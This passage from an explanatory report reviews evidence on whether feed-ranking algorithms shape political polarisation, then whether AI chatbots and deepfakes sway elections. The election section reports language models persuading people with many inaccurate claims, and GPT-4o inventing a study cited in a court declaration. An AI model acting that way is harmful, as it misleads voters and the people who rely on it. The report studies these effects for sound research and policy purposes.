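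Two studies led by the economist Levi Boxell provide evidence to the contrary. Williams relies on both in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. The first found that between 1996 and 2016 polarisation grew most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. The second tracked affective polarisation in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States, where the increase began long before social media, and fell in half of the countries, including during years when social media was spreading.

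These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that social media polarises everyone who uses it and is the main reason for the American trend. They are weaker evidence against a smaller or less direct effect. Older Americans who never open Facebook may watch television programmes about what politicians post there. And a country where polarisation fell by 5 points might have seen it fall by 8 without social media. Comparing national trends can show that other forces were stronger, but not that social media had no effect.

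### Is the algorithm a scapegoat?

Dan Williams, a British philosopher, has made one of the fullest cases that algorithms had little effect. He disputes what he calls the "wrecking ball" narrative, in which social media shattered a fairly healthy public life. He argues that political ignorance, conspiracy theories and propaganda are old problems, and cites research that found no systematic evidence of a rise in conspiracy thinking. The American parties began to separate when they realigned over civil rights. Partisan talk radio and cable news followed in the 1980s and 1990s, and 57% of Republicans and people who lean Republican still regularly get news from Fox.

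He also points out that false news and distrust of institutions are much more common on the American right, yet platforms do not run separate algorithms for conservatives and liberals. He thinks the "diploma divide" is a better explanation, in which graduates have moved towards the Democrats while white voters without degrees have moved towards the Republicans and come to distrust institutions that graduates run.

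The historical argument is strong against the claim that feeds started polarisation, but feeds could still have made it worse. The argument from asymmetry is weaker, because a formula that rewards engagement treats people differently when they behave differently, as Maya's feed does depending on whether she replies to her cousin. If one party's supporters respond more to false or angry posts, or its politicians write more of them, the same software could affect the two sides very unequally.

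Williams has "moderately strong" confidence that social media is not the primary cause of America's problems with truth and trust, and very high confidence that it is not the only one. He accepts that platforms may accelerate harmful trends and help radicalise some people, and that nobody can test what would happen if a society gave them up for years. In a later essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argues that social media did change politics, mainly by removing editors' and broadcasters' control over which opinions reached the public. Views that were already popular but seldom heard, including populist ones, then became visible and normal.

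This brings him closer to his critics than the first essay suggests. In *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, Nathan Witkin of arachnemag proposes treating social media and the smartphone as a new institution rather than as a source of messages. On that view, it is a mistake to look for the effect in month-to-month changes in individual users' opinions. In a reply to Williams, Witkin suggested that social media may have radicalised elites more than ordinary voters. He also doubted that ratings of the two parties capture what has changed, since many Americans now identify with neither. For example, a voter who has come to despise both parties equally would have a thermometer gap of zero.

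Some evidence supports the route through elites. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians and attributed it partly to the approval they got for uncivil tweets. If that is right, ranking could make politics less civil even for people who have never had an account, and paying a few thousand users to leave Facebook would not reveal it. But politicians can also win approval for incivility on a chronological feed, so the study does not show that ranking caused the rise.

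Much of the disagreement is therefore about which part of social media matters. Williams and his critics could both be right that social media changed politics, and a law that changed only how posts are ranked could still achieve little. Several kinds of evidence would help decide between their views.

The most direct test would be an experiment that changed the feed for whole networks of friends, or whole towns, and left others alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no such experiment. If people influence one another as they suggest, changing everyone's feed in a town should have a larger effect than making the same change for scattered individuals. If Williams is right, the effect should be small in both cases. The study would need to last for years and include people new to the platform.

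Researchers could also compare places where most people use ranked feeds with similar places where people mainly use messaging apps, which show posts in chronological order. Similar political changes in both would suggest that losing the old gatekeepers mattered more than the algorithm. To test whether ranking affects politics through its influence on elites, researchers could check whether politicians' language changes soon after a platform changes what its formula rewards, and whether it changes less among politicians who rarely post. That would require platforms to publish the dates and details of major ranking changes, which Facebook did not do for most of its 63 emergency measures.

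## What have experiments run without the platforms found?

Researchers can test a feed without the platform's permission by paying people to use a setting it already offers, or to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear on the screen. The company then has no say over the questions or the design. But the samples are smaller, and researchers see less of what people do, because these extensions work only on computers and most people read social media on their phones.

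Three large experiments of this kind have found small effects on political attitudes. One moved some users' opinions to the right, and two changed how people felt about the other party.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, people who used X could choose between a ranked feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Participants reported which feed they normally used, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished the study had started on the ranked feed, which was X's default.

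Some people therefore had to switch from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others had to switch from ranked to chronological. The researchers compared each group with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. Meta's chronological-feed experiment had tested only the switch from ranked to chronological.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
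| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

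The null result for switching off is fairly informative. The published estimate and P-value for the combined measure imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 SD. This interval excludes a leftward shift anywhere near as large as the rightward shift from switching on.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. Several hundred participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. Posts from political activists were also more common in the ranked feed, and posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

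Suppose Maya's conservative cousin tries the ranked feed, likes an activist's posts about immigration and follows the activist. If the cousin later returns to the chronological feed, it will still show the activist's posts. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow many such accounts, so switching it off would change less of what they see.

The records of 2,387 participants who shared their account names fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on later followed more conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the increase was mostly in accounts of activists. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

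This is good evidence that a ranked feed can have lasting effects on what people see. The evidence for lasting effects on their opinions is less direct, because the experiment did not switch the same people on and then off. The accounts people followed probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. For those extra 3.7% of people to account for the whole average shift of 0.12 SD, they would have had to move by more than 3 SD on average. Some of the effect presumably came from reading the ranked feed itself, or from people who already followed conservatives and added more.

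People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently from other users. They were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results, but the researchers could not adjust for everything. For example, a person who dislikes being steered might both avoid the ranked feed and respond to it in an unusual way.

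### How much weight the result can bear

The evidence for the rightward shift comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, of whom 580 switched and 626 stayed. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers caution that their sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

The effect is also large for this kind of research. A referee who assessed the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) wrote that field experiments with algorithms usually change attitudes by much less than 0.10 SD. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. The confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD,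 and the true effect may well be in the lower part of that range.

Compliance and dropout are smaller worries. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension showed that 89% of those who ran it were on the right feed. People using the wrong feed would normally make the measured effect too small. About a fifth of participants left before the final survey. Dropout rates were almost identical for the two feeds, though slightly higher among people who had to switch (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout did not explain them.

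The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since changed its ranking system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which in that setting was conservative content. The same kind of ranking might favour the left elsewhere. Another expert in the same article notes that the participants already used X often, so the experiment cannot show how the algorithm would affect new users.

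### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranked feed but changed the position of hostile political posts. *Science* published the work in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

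The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and involved 1,256 people, all Democrats or Republicans. The researchers left the feeds alone for the first three days. For the next seven, an extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds, which reduced the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, the extension added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which increased exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a comparison group with unchanged ranking.

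People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their comparison group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects were similar in size even though the changes in exposure were very different. Posts in which a reader's own side attacks the other may have an especially strong effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

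Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to at least three years of the usual rise in partisan hostility in the United States. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain agreed that two degrees is meaningful in this field. But the researchers measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded within a week. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Participants also rated only the other party on the thermometer, not their own.

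The findings are also limited because the participants may not resemble the general population, as another expert told Science Media Centre Spain. They used X on a computer, agreed to install the extension and had feeds with at least 5% political content. The political content requirement excluded about a quarter of the people screened.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds for their suggestion that platforms could, at little cost, change how many hostile posts people see. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their comparison group. If the experiment could not distinguish this doubling from chance, it could easily have missed a loss that would matter to a company.

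The experiment also doesn't show that X's ranking promotes hostile posts, because everyone started with the same ranked feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified divisive posts. Brady's team built its own engagement ranking on Bluesky, a smaller platform that allows custom feeds, and tested it on 2,000 people around the 2024 election. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *A Detox for Social Media*, the ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the engagement ranking also overestimated how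 much their network disliked the other side. That mistake could eventually affect their own feelings.

### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest of the three experiments, which tested five replacements for the platforms' usual rankings. The researchers chose three through a competition among other researchers and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 participants saw feeds ordered by one of the five rankings or, in the comparison group, by the platforms' own.

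| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Lower, not significant |
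| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 news sources, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 SD |

The researchers had planned to combine all five rankings for their main analysis. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, on an index that included a feeling thermometer and questions about having friends in each party. The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other party, but also cooler towards their own.

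Stray and colleagues put the yearly rise in the American thermometer gap at about 0.6 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of it. Meta's deactivation study cites an estimate that affective polarisation grows by 0.021 SD a year. At that rate, the fall of 0.027 SD in the full index reverses only about 15 months of growth. Stray and colleagues also think that six months was long enough for the effect to level off. If so, a platform that adopted these rankings would get a single small drop rather than a new one every year. If the usual rise continued, the gap would return to its old level within about two and a half years, though it would still be lower than without the change.

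The effects on use were small and differed by platform. Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform, at least on computers.

Users' scores on an index of good and bad experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing content that was bad for the world, fell by 0.038 SD. Most of the fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both put posts from strangers into the feed and may have pushed out posts that people valued. The ranking that moved toxic posts down is the most promising of the five because it reduced polarisation without a significant fall in these scores, although the experiment could not reliably separate its effect from that of Uprank Bridging.

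The rankings had no detectable effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party and support for political violence. Even Add News did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The polarisation result is less secure than one might expect from the number of participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey, far fewer than the roughly 12,000 the researchers had hoped for. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the losses mainly made the estimates less precise. The main text gives a P-value below 0.05 and mentions no correction for having ten primary outcomes, whereas the Meta project required its results to remain significant after such a correction. The experiment also had some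 ties to the technology industry. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped pay for the two rankings that use its software, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

### Why the Meta results can be true as well

Moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, either in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X or in the Meta project's experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues' new finding comes from moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one, which the Meta project did not try.

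The Meta project mostly measured whether the two parties' supporters were moving apart, while the experiment on X also measured which way opinions moved. If everyone in a country moved one point to the right on a seven-point scale, public opinion would change a great deal but the distance between the parties would stay the same. On affective polarisation, Gauthier and colleagues' null results in both directions match Meta's.

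Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also ranked posts differently. In a blog post about the Meta experiment, the political scientist Kevin Munger stressed that Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content than a chronological feed did, and much less from untrustworthy sources. X's algorithm showed its users more politics and less news from established outlets. There is no reason to expect both algorithms to affect opinions in the same way.

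The studies that reduced hostility made more targeted changes to the feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts and left most other posts alone. Meta's chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of the effects may have cancelled out. On Facebook, it cut uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. This may explain why less incivility did not make people warmer towards the other party, but that is a guess, because no experiment has repeated Piccardi and colleagues' exact change on Facebook alone.

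The effect sizes are also compatible. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD, which is too small for several of the Meta experiments, including the one on like-minded sources, to have ruled out. It also lies well within the deactivation experiment's confidence interval for Facebook.

The three experiments support a weaker version of the original claim, which is that a feed's ranking can slightly affect political attitudes on some platforms. None of them tested Pariser's theory that the harm comes from showing each person a different, agreeable selection. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, the effect came from how hostile the posts were.

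### The remedies in law and the remedies tested

The laws and bills on feeds propose three kinds of change, and each resembles something that researchers have tested.

| Legal remedy | Closest test | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| An option to leave the personalised feed (Thune's bill, Digital Services Act) | Switching the algorithm off on Facebook, Instagram and X | None detected |
| No personalised feed for minors by default (House draft, New York) | Staying on X's chronological feed instead of switching the algorithm on | Less conservative policy views, no change in affective polarisation |
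| Changes to the ranking to reduce a systemic risk (Digital Services Act) | Moving hostile posts down, and the five alternative rankings | Slightly less hostility between parties |

The most common remedy, an option to leave the ranked feed, therefore has the least evidence that it would reduce polarisation. Across three platforms, two separate teams found no change in attitudes when people who had used a ranked feed for years left it. The option may still be worth having for privacy or choice.

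Even this comparison is generous, because a feed without profiling need not be the chronological one that researchers tested. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a model that separates the two parts of a typical ranking. One setting, λ, controls personalisation. At 0 everyone sees the same list of news stories, and at 1 the left, centre and right each get a list based only on their own group's clicks. The other setting, η, controls how much extra credit a story gets when a reader also likes or shares it. Each click adds to a story's popularity as follows:

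- within the reader's own group: 1, or 1 + η if the reader likes or shares the story
- in the other groups: the same amount multiplied by (1 − λ)

A ban on profiling would set λ to 0 but let the platform choose η. At the model's highest value, η = 100, one reader who clicks and shares counts as much as 101 readers who only click. People with extreme views like and share more, so their favourite stories could rise to the top of a list that everybody sees. In an experiment with hundreds of people, D'Ignazi and colleagues found that turning both settings up led to more extreme and more divided reading than leaving both at zero. They did not test a high η without personalisation on real people, the case that matters most for these laws, and they measured people's clicks rather than changes in their beliefs.

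The experiment also differs from a law that would only offer a choice of feed, because Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on an assigned one and sent them two reminders. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Yet only 24% of the experiment's participants on X had been using the chronological feed, although it was available in another tab. The two groups are not the same, but the gap between the percentages suggests that many people who say they prefer a chronological feed don't switch to it. Among the heaviest users of social media, more preferred the algorithm (44%) than a chronological feed (38%), so they may be the least likely to switch.

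Default settings for minors avoid that problem. They would also keep some people from ever starting on a ranked feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found that starting on one had an effect. But their study gives little support to a law about teenagers, because the average participant was about 50 years old and the effect was on opinions about Trump and Ukraine, not on sleep, compulsive use or the other harms that legislators cite.

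The best evidence is for changing what ranks highly, though the effects are small. They might be larger if a platform made the change for everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kinds of post will spread, and so gradually change what they write. Stray and colleagues likewise expect politicians and journalists to adapt if constructive posts do better. Like the Meta experiments, theirs altered too few feeds to test this.

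This remedy is also the hardest to write into law, because somebody has to decide which posts to move. Piccardi and colleagues' list of harmful features includes opposition to bipartisanship, but a politician may have good reasons to reject a deal with the other party. Add News depends on a list of credible sources, and Diverse Approval depends on a language model's prediction of what Republicans and Democrats would like. Researchers can make such choices for volunteers, but a government that made them for a whole country would be deciding which political opinions people see first.

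## Does the evidence support fears about AI and elections?

The claim that AI will sway elections is the claim about AI most similar to the filter bubble claim. One version is about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people made with AI. Another is about chatbots, programs that hold conversations and could argue with millions of voters at once. Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions within minutes, but there is no good evidence that chatbots or deepfakes have decided an election.

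The four steps apply to elections with only minor adjustments. AI-made messages must reach voters (exposure) and change their opinions or votes (attitude). These shifts must be large and one-sided enough to affect an election result (society), and a law must be able to prevent this (remedy).

### The warnings about 2024

In October 2023, Nancy Gibbs, director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, predicted that history would remember 2024 as the first AI election (*AI and Democracy*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes a forecast of "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), Berkeley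 computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that he was certain AI misinformation would affect the US election but did not know by how much, a prediction that almost no result could have disproved.

Some of the feared cases did occur. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. But later counts found less deception than the forecasts implied. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had collected worldwide. Half had no deceptive intent, and the rest would have been cheap to imitate without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. Both counts omit fakes that nobody noticed, and Meta had an interest in a low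 figure. Still, *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* also notes that many of the year's most influential images and clips showed real events.

Months of warnings about deepfakes may have done some harm by making it easier to dismiss genuine photographs. During the campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that the crowd was real and that thousands of people had seen it.

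Simon and Altay think the forecasts failed because mass persuasion is hard with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. This is a good argument about deepfakes, which reach people much as adverts do, but a weaker one about chatbots, which, unlike adverts, can answer a voter's objections.

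The quiet result in 2024 also shows only that AI had no enormous, obvious effect. Linzer and Harper (2025) warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking that quiet for stability, and campaigns have since used AI much more.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 164 political adverts made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that spending on AI adverts had reached $187 million by the end of the campaign, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, and that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the adverts. The $187 million is still small compared with the $15 billion or more that Simon and Altay report for all spending in the 2024 cycle.

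Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes an AI campaign advert in which a Democratic Senate candidate laughs at a card reading "Death to America". Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

Javaid's post-election report for NPR was titled *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Election results cannot establish that the adverts had no effect, though this may be true. The adverts could have reduced Talarico's vote share by a percentage point without changing the outcome. Measuring their effect would require comparing voters who saw them with similar voters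 who saw ordinary adverts or none.

Voters also encountered AI when they looked for information. In a political consultants' foundation survey cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-made images, recordings or videos, even their own.

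The exposure step is at least partly true because many voters now see AI-made political material, though much of it may be neither false nor persuasive.

### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

The best evidence for the attitude step comes from experiments in Britain. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, 76,977 adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Each person in the treatment group then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues in total. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again, including a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

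The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so a person who would otherwise have answered 40 would answer about 49. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

A reader of Pariser might expect personal data to be the main source of this power. In fact, telling the models about a participant's views or background added only 0.43 points on average. Other changes mattered more:

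- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- **Further training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently.
- **Choosing among replies.** A second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older GPT-4o.
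- **Instructions.** Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

More persuasion usually came with less accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that makes 22 claims in a short conversation starts to run out of true ones.

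*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The table gives effects on opinion in points on the same 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
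| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speeds and message lengths, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants were also poor at spotting inaccurate claims.

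Opinions about well-known candidates appear harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

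All these effects fade. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the American shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human effect was no longer detectable. Some of AI's effect lasted, which suggests people were not simply giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

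The evidence for the attitude step is therefore stronger than it was for feeds. Meta's experiments changed what people saw for months without a detectable effect on polarisation, whereas these conversations had clear effects within minutes in several countries. Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured, since an opinion on a single policy, given minutes after hearing the case for it, should be easier to change than feelings about a party built up over decades.

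### From a paid study to an election

Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using 14,779 British adults. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

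But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Factual argument was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. In an election, they might therefore do more to mobilise a candidate's supporters than to convert opponents. This is only a possibility, because signing a petition at the end of a chat takes much less effort than going to vote days later.

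None of the British experiments measured votes. The researchers also paid people to take part, so the chatbots had an attentive audience that a campaign would struggle to find. Hackenburg and colleagues call this difficulty a critical bottleneck in their 2025 paper.

A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters use it. Suppose a campaign in an election with a million voters persuades 1% of them to talk to its chatbot just before polling day, and 3% of those 10,000 people switch from the other candidate. Each of the 300 switches changes the margin by two votes, so the margin shifts by 600 votes, or 0.06 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race, and the shift would be smaller if the other side had a chatbot too.

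Now suppose that 40% of voters use the same chatbot, and that it favours one candidate enough to switch 3 in every 100 of them. The margin changes by 24,000 votes, or 2.4 points. The 3% is probably much too high for ordinary use, but even a tenth of that effect would gain the candidate more votes than the campaign's own chatbot did. This case also resembles the worry about feeds more closely, because a single company would control the system and hold the records of its answers. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern when they compare AI with human persuaders, noting that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

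Effects on society remain unproven for AI, as they do for social media feeds. Researchers still lack evidence on how often people discuss politics with chatbots without being paid to, whether the chatbots' answers lean one way, and whether any effect lasts until people vote.

### Laws against election deepfakes

Legislators have concentrated on deepfakes, and more than two dozen US states have laws on them. Some prohibit deceptive fakes near an election, and others require a label. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, report that this patchwork leaves many adverts with no disclosure.

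California's 2024 law prohibited people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive election fakes in the 120 days before a vote. In the law's opening findings, the legislature declared that the state was entering its first AI election. It supported the warning largely with imagined cases, such as a fake video of an official admitting that voting machines were insecure, and gave no estimate of how fakes affect votes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such fakes, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

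Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law. The state defended it with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The state needed evidence of how deepfake videos influence political attitudes and behaviour, but a study the declaration cited on this did not exist. GPT-4o had invented the reference when Hancock used it to help draft the document. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration but, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, refused to suspend the law.

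These cases show a practical problem with basing a law on a disputed claim. Laws on algorithmic feeds could be justified by privacy or consumer choice, but a ban on political speech needs a stronger justification. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that new limits on AI speech may breach the First Amendment and would do little to reduce the threat. Chiacchiaro (2025), in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, recommends passing an amended version of a federal bill on deceptive AI in elections and requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

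Disclosure is easier to defend in court, but it probably would not make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. In the experiments on candidates, Nature Asia reports, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still changed. Labels may be worthwhile anyway, because voters deserve to know what they are looking at. A law about fake recordings would not cover a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate in text, although the best evidence of persuasion comes from such chatbots.

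Rules against lying about how to vote have a firmer basis because the case for them doesn't depend on AI content changing voters' attitudes. A false instruction can keep people at home without changing their opinions. Within weeks of the New Hampshire call, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI voices.

### Appel's lessons from social media

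Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, proposes applying to generative AI what governments and companies learned from social media platforms. Appel, then at Stanford, disclosed having worked on two research projects with Meta. Appel recommends that companies counter political bias, and the perception of it, through measures such as transparency, access for researchers and more choice for users. Appel also recommends that they employ teams to protect elections and young people, hire people who know the countries where their products are used, and join others in funding more social science on AI's effects.

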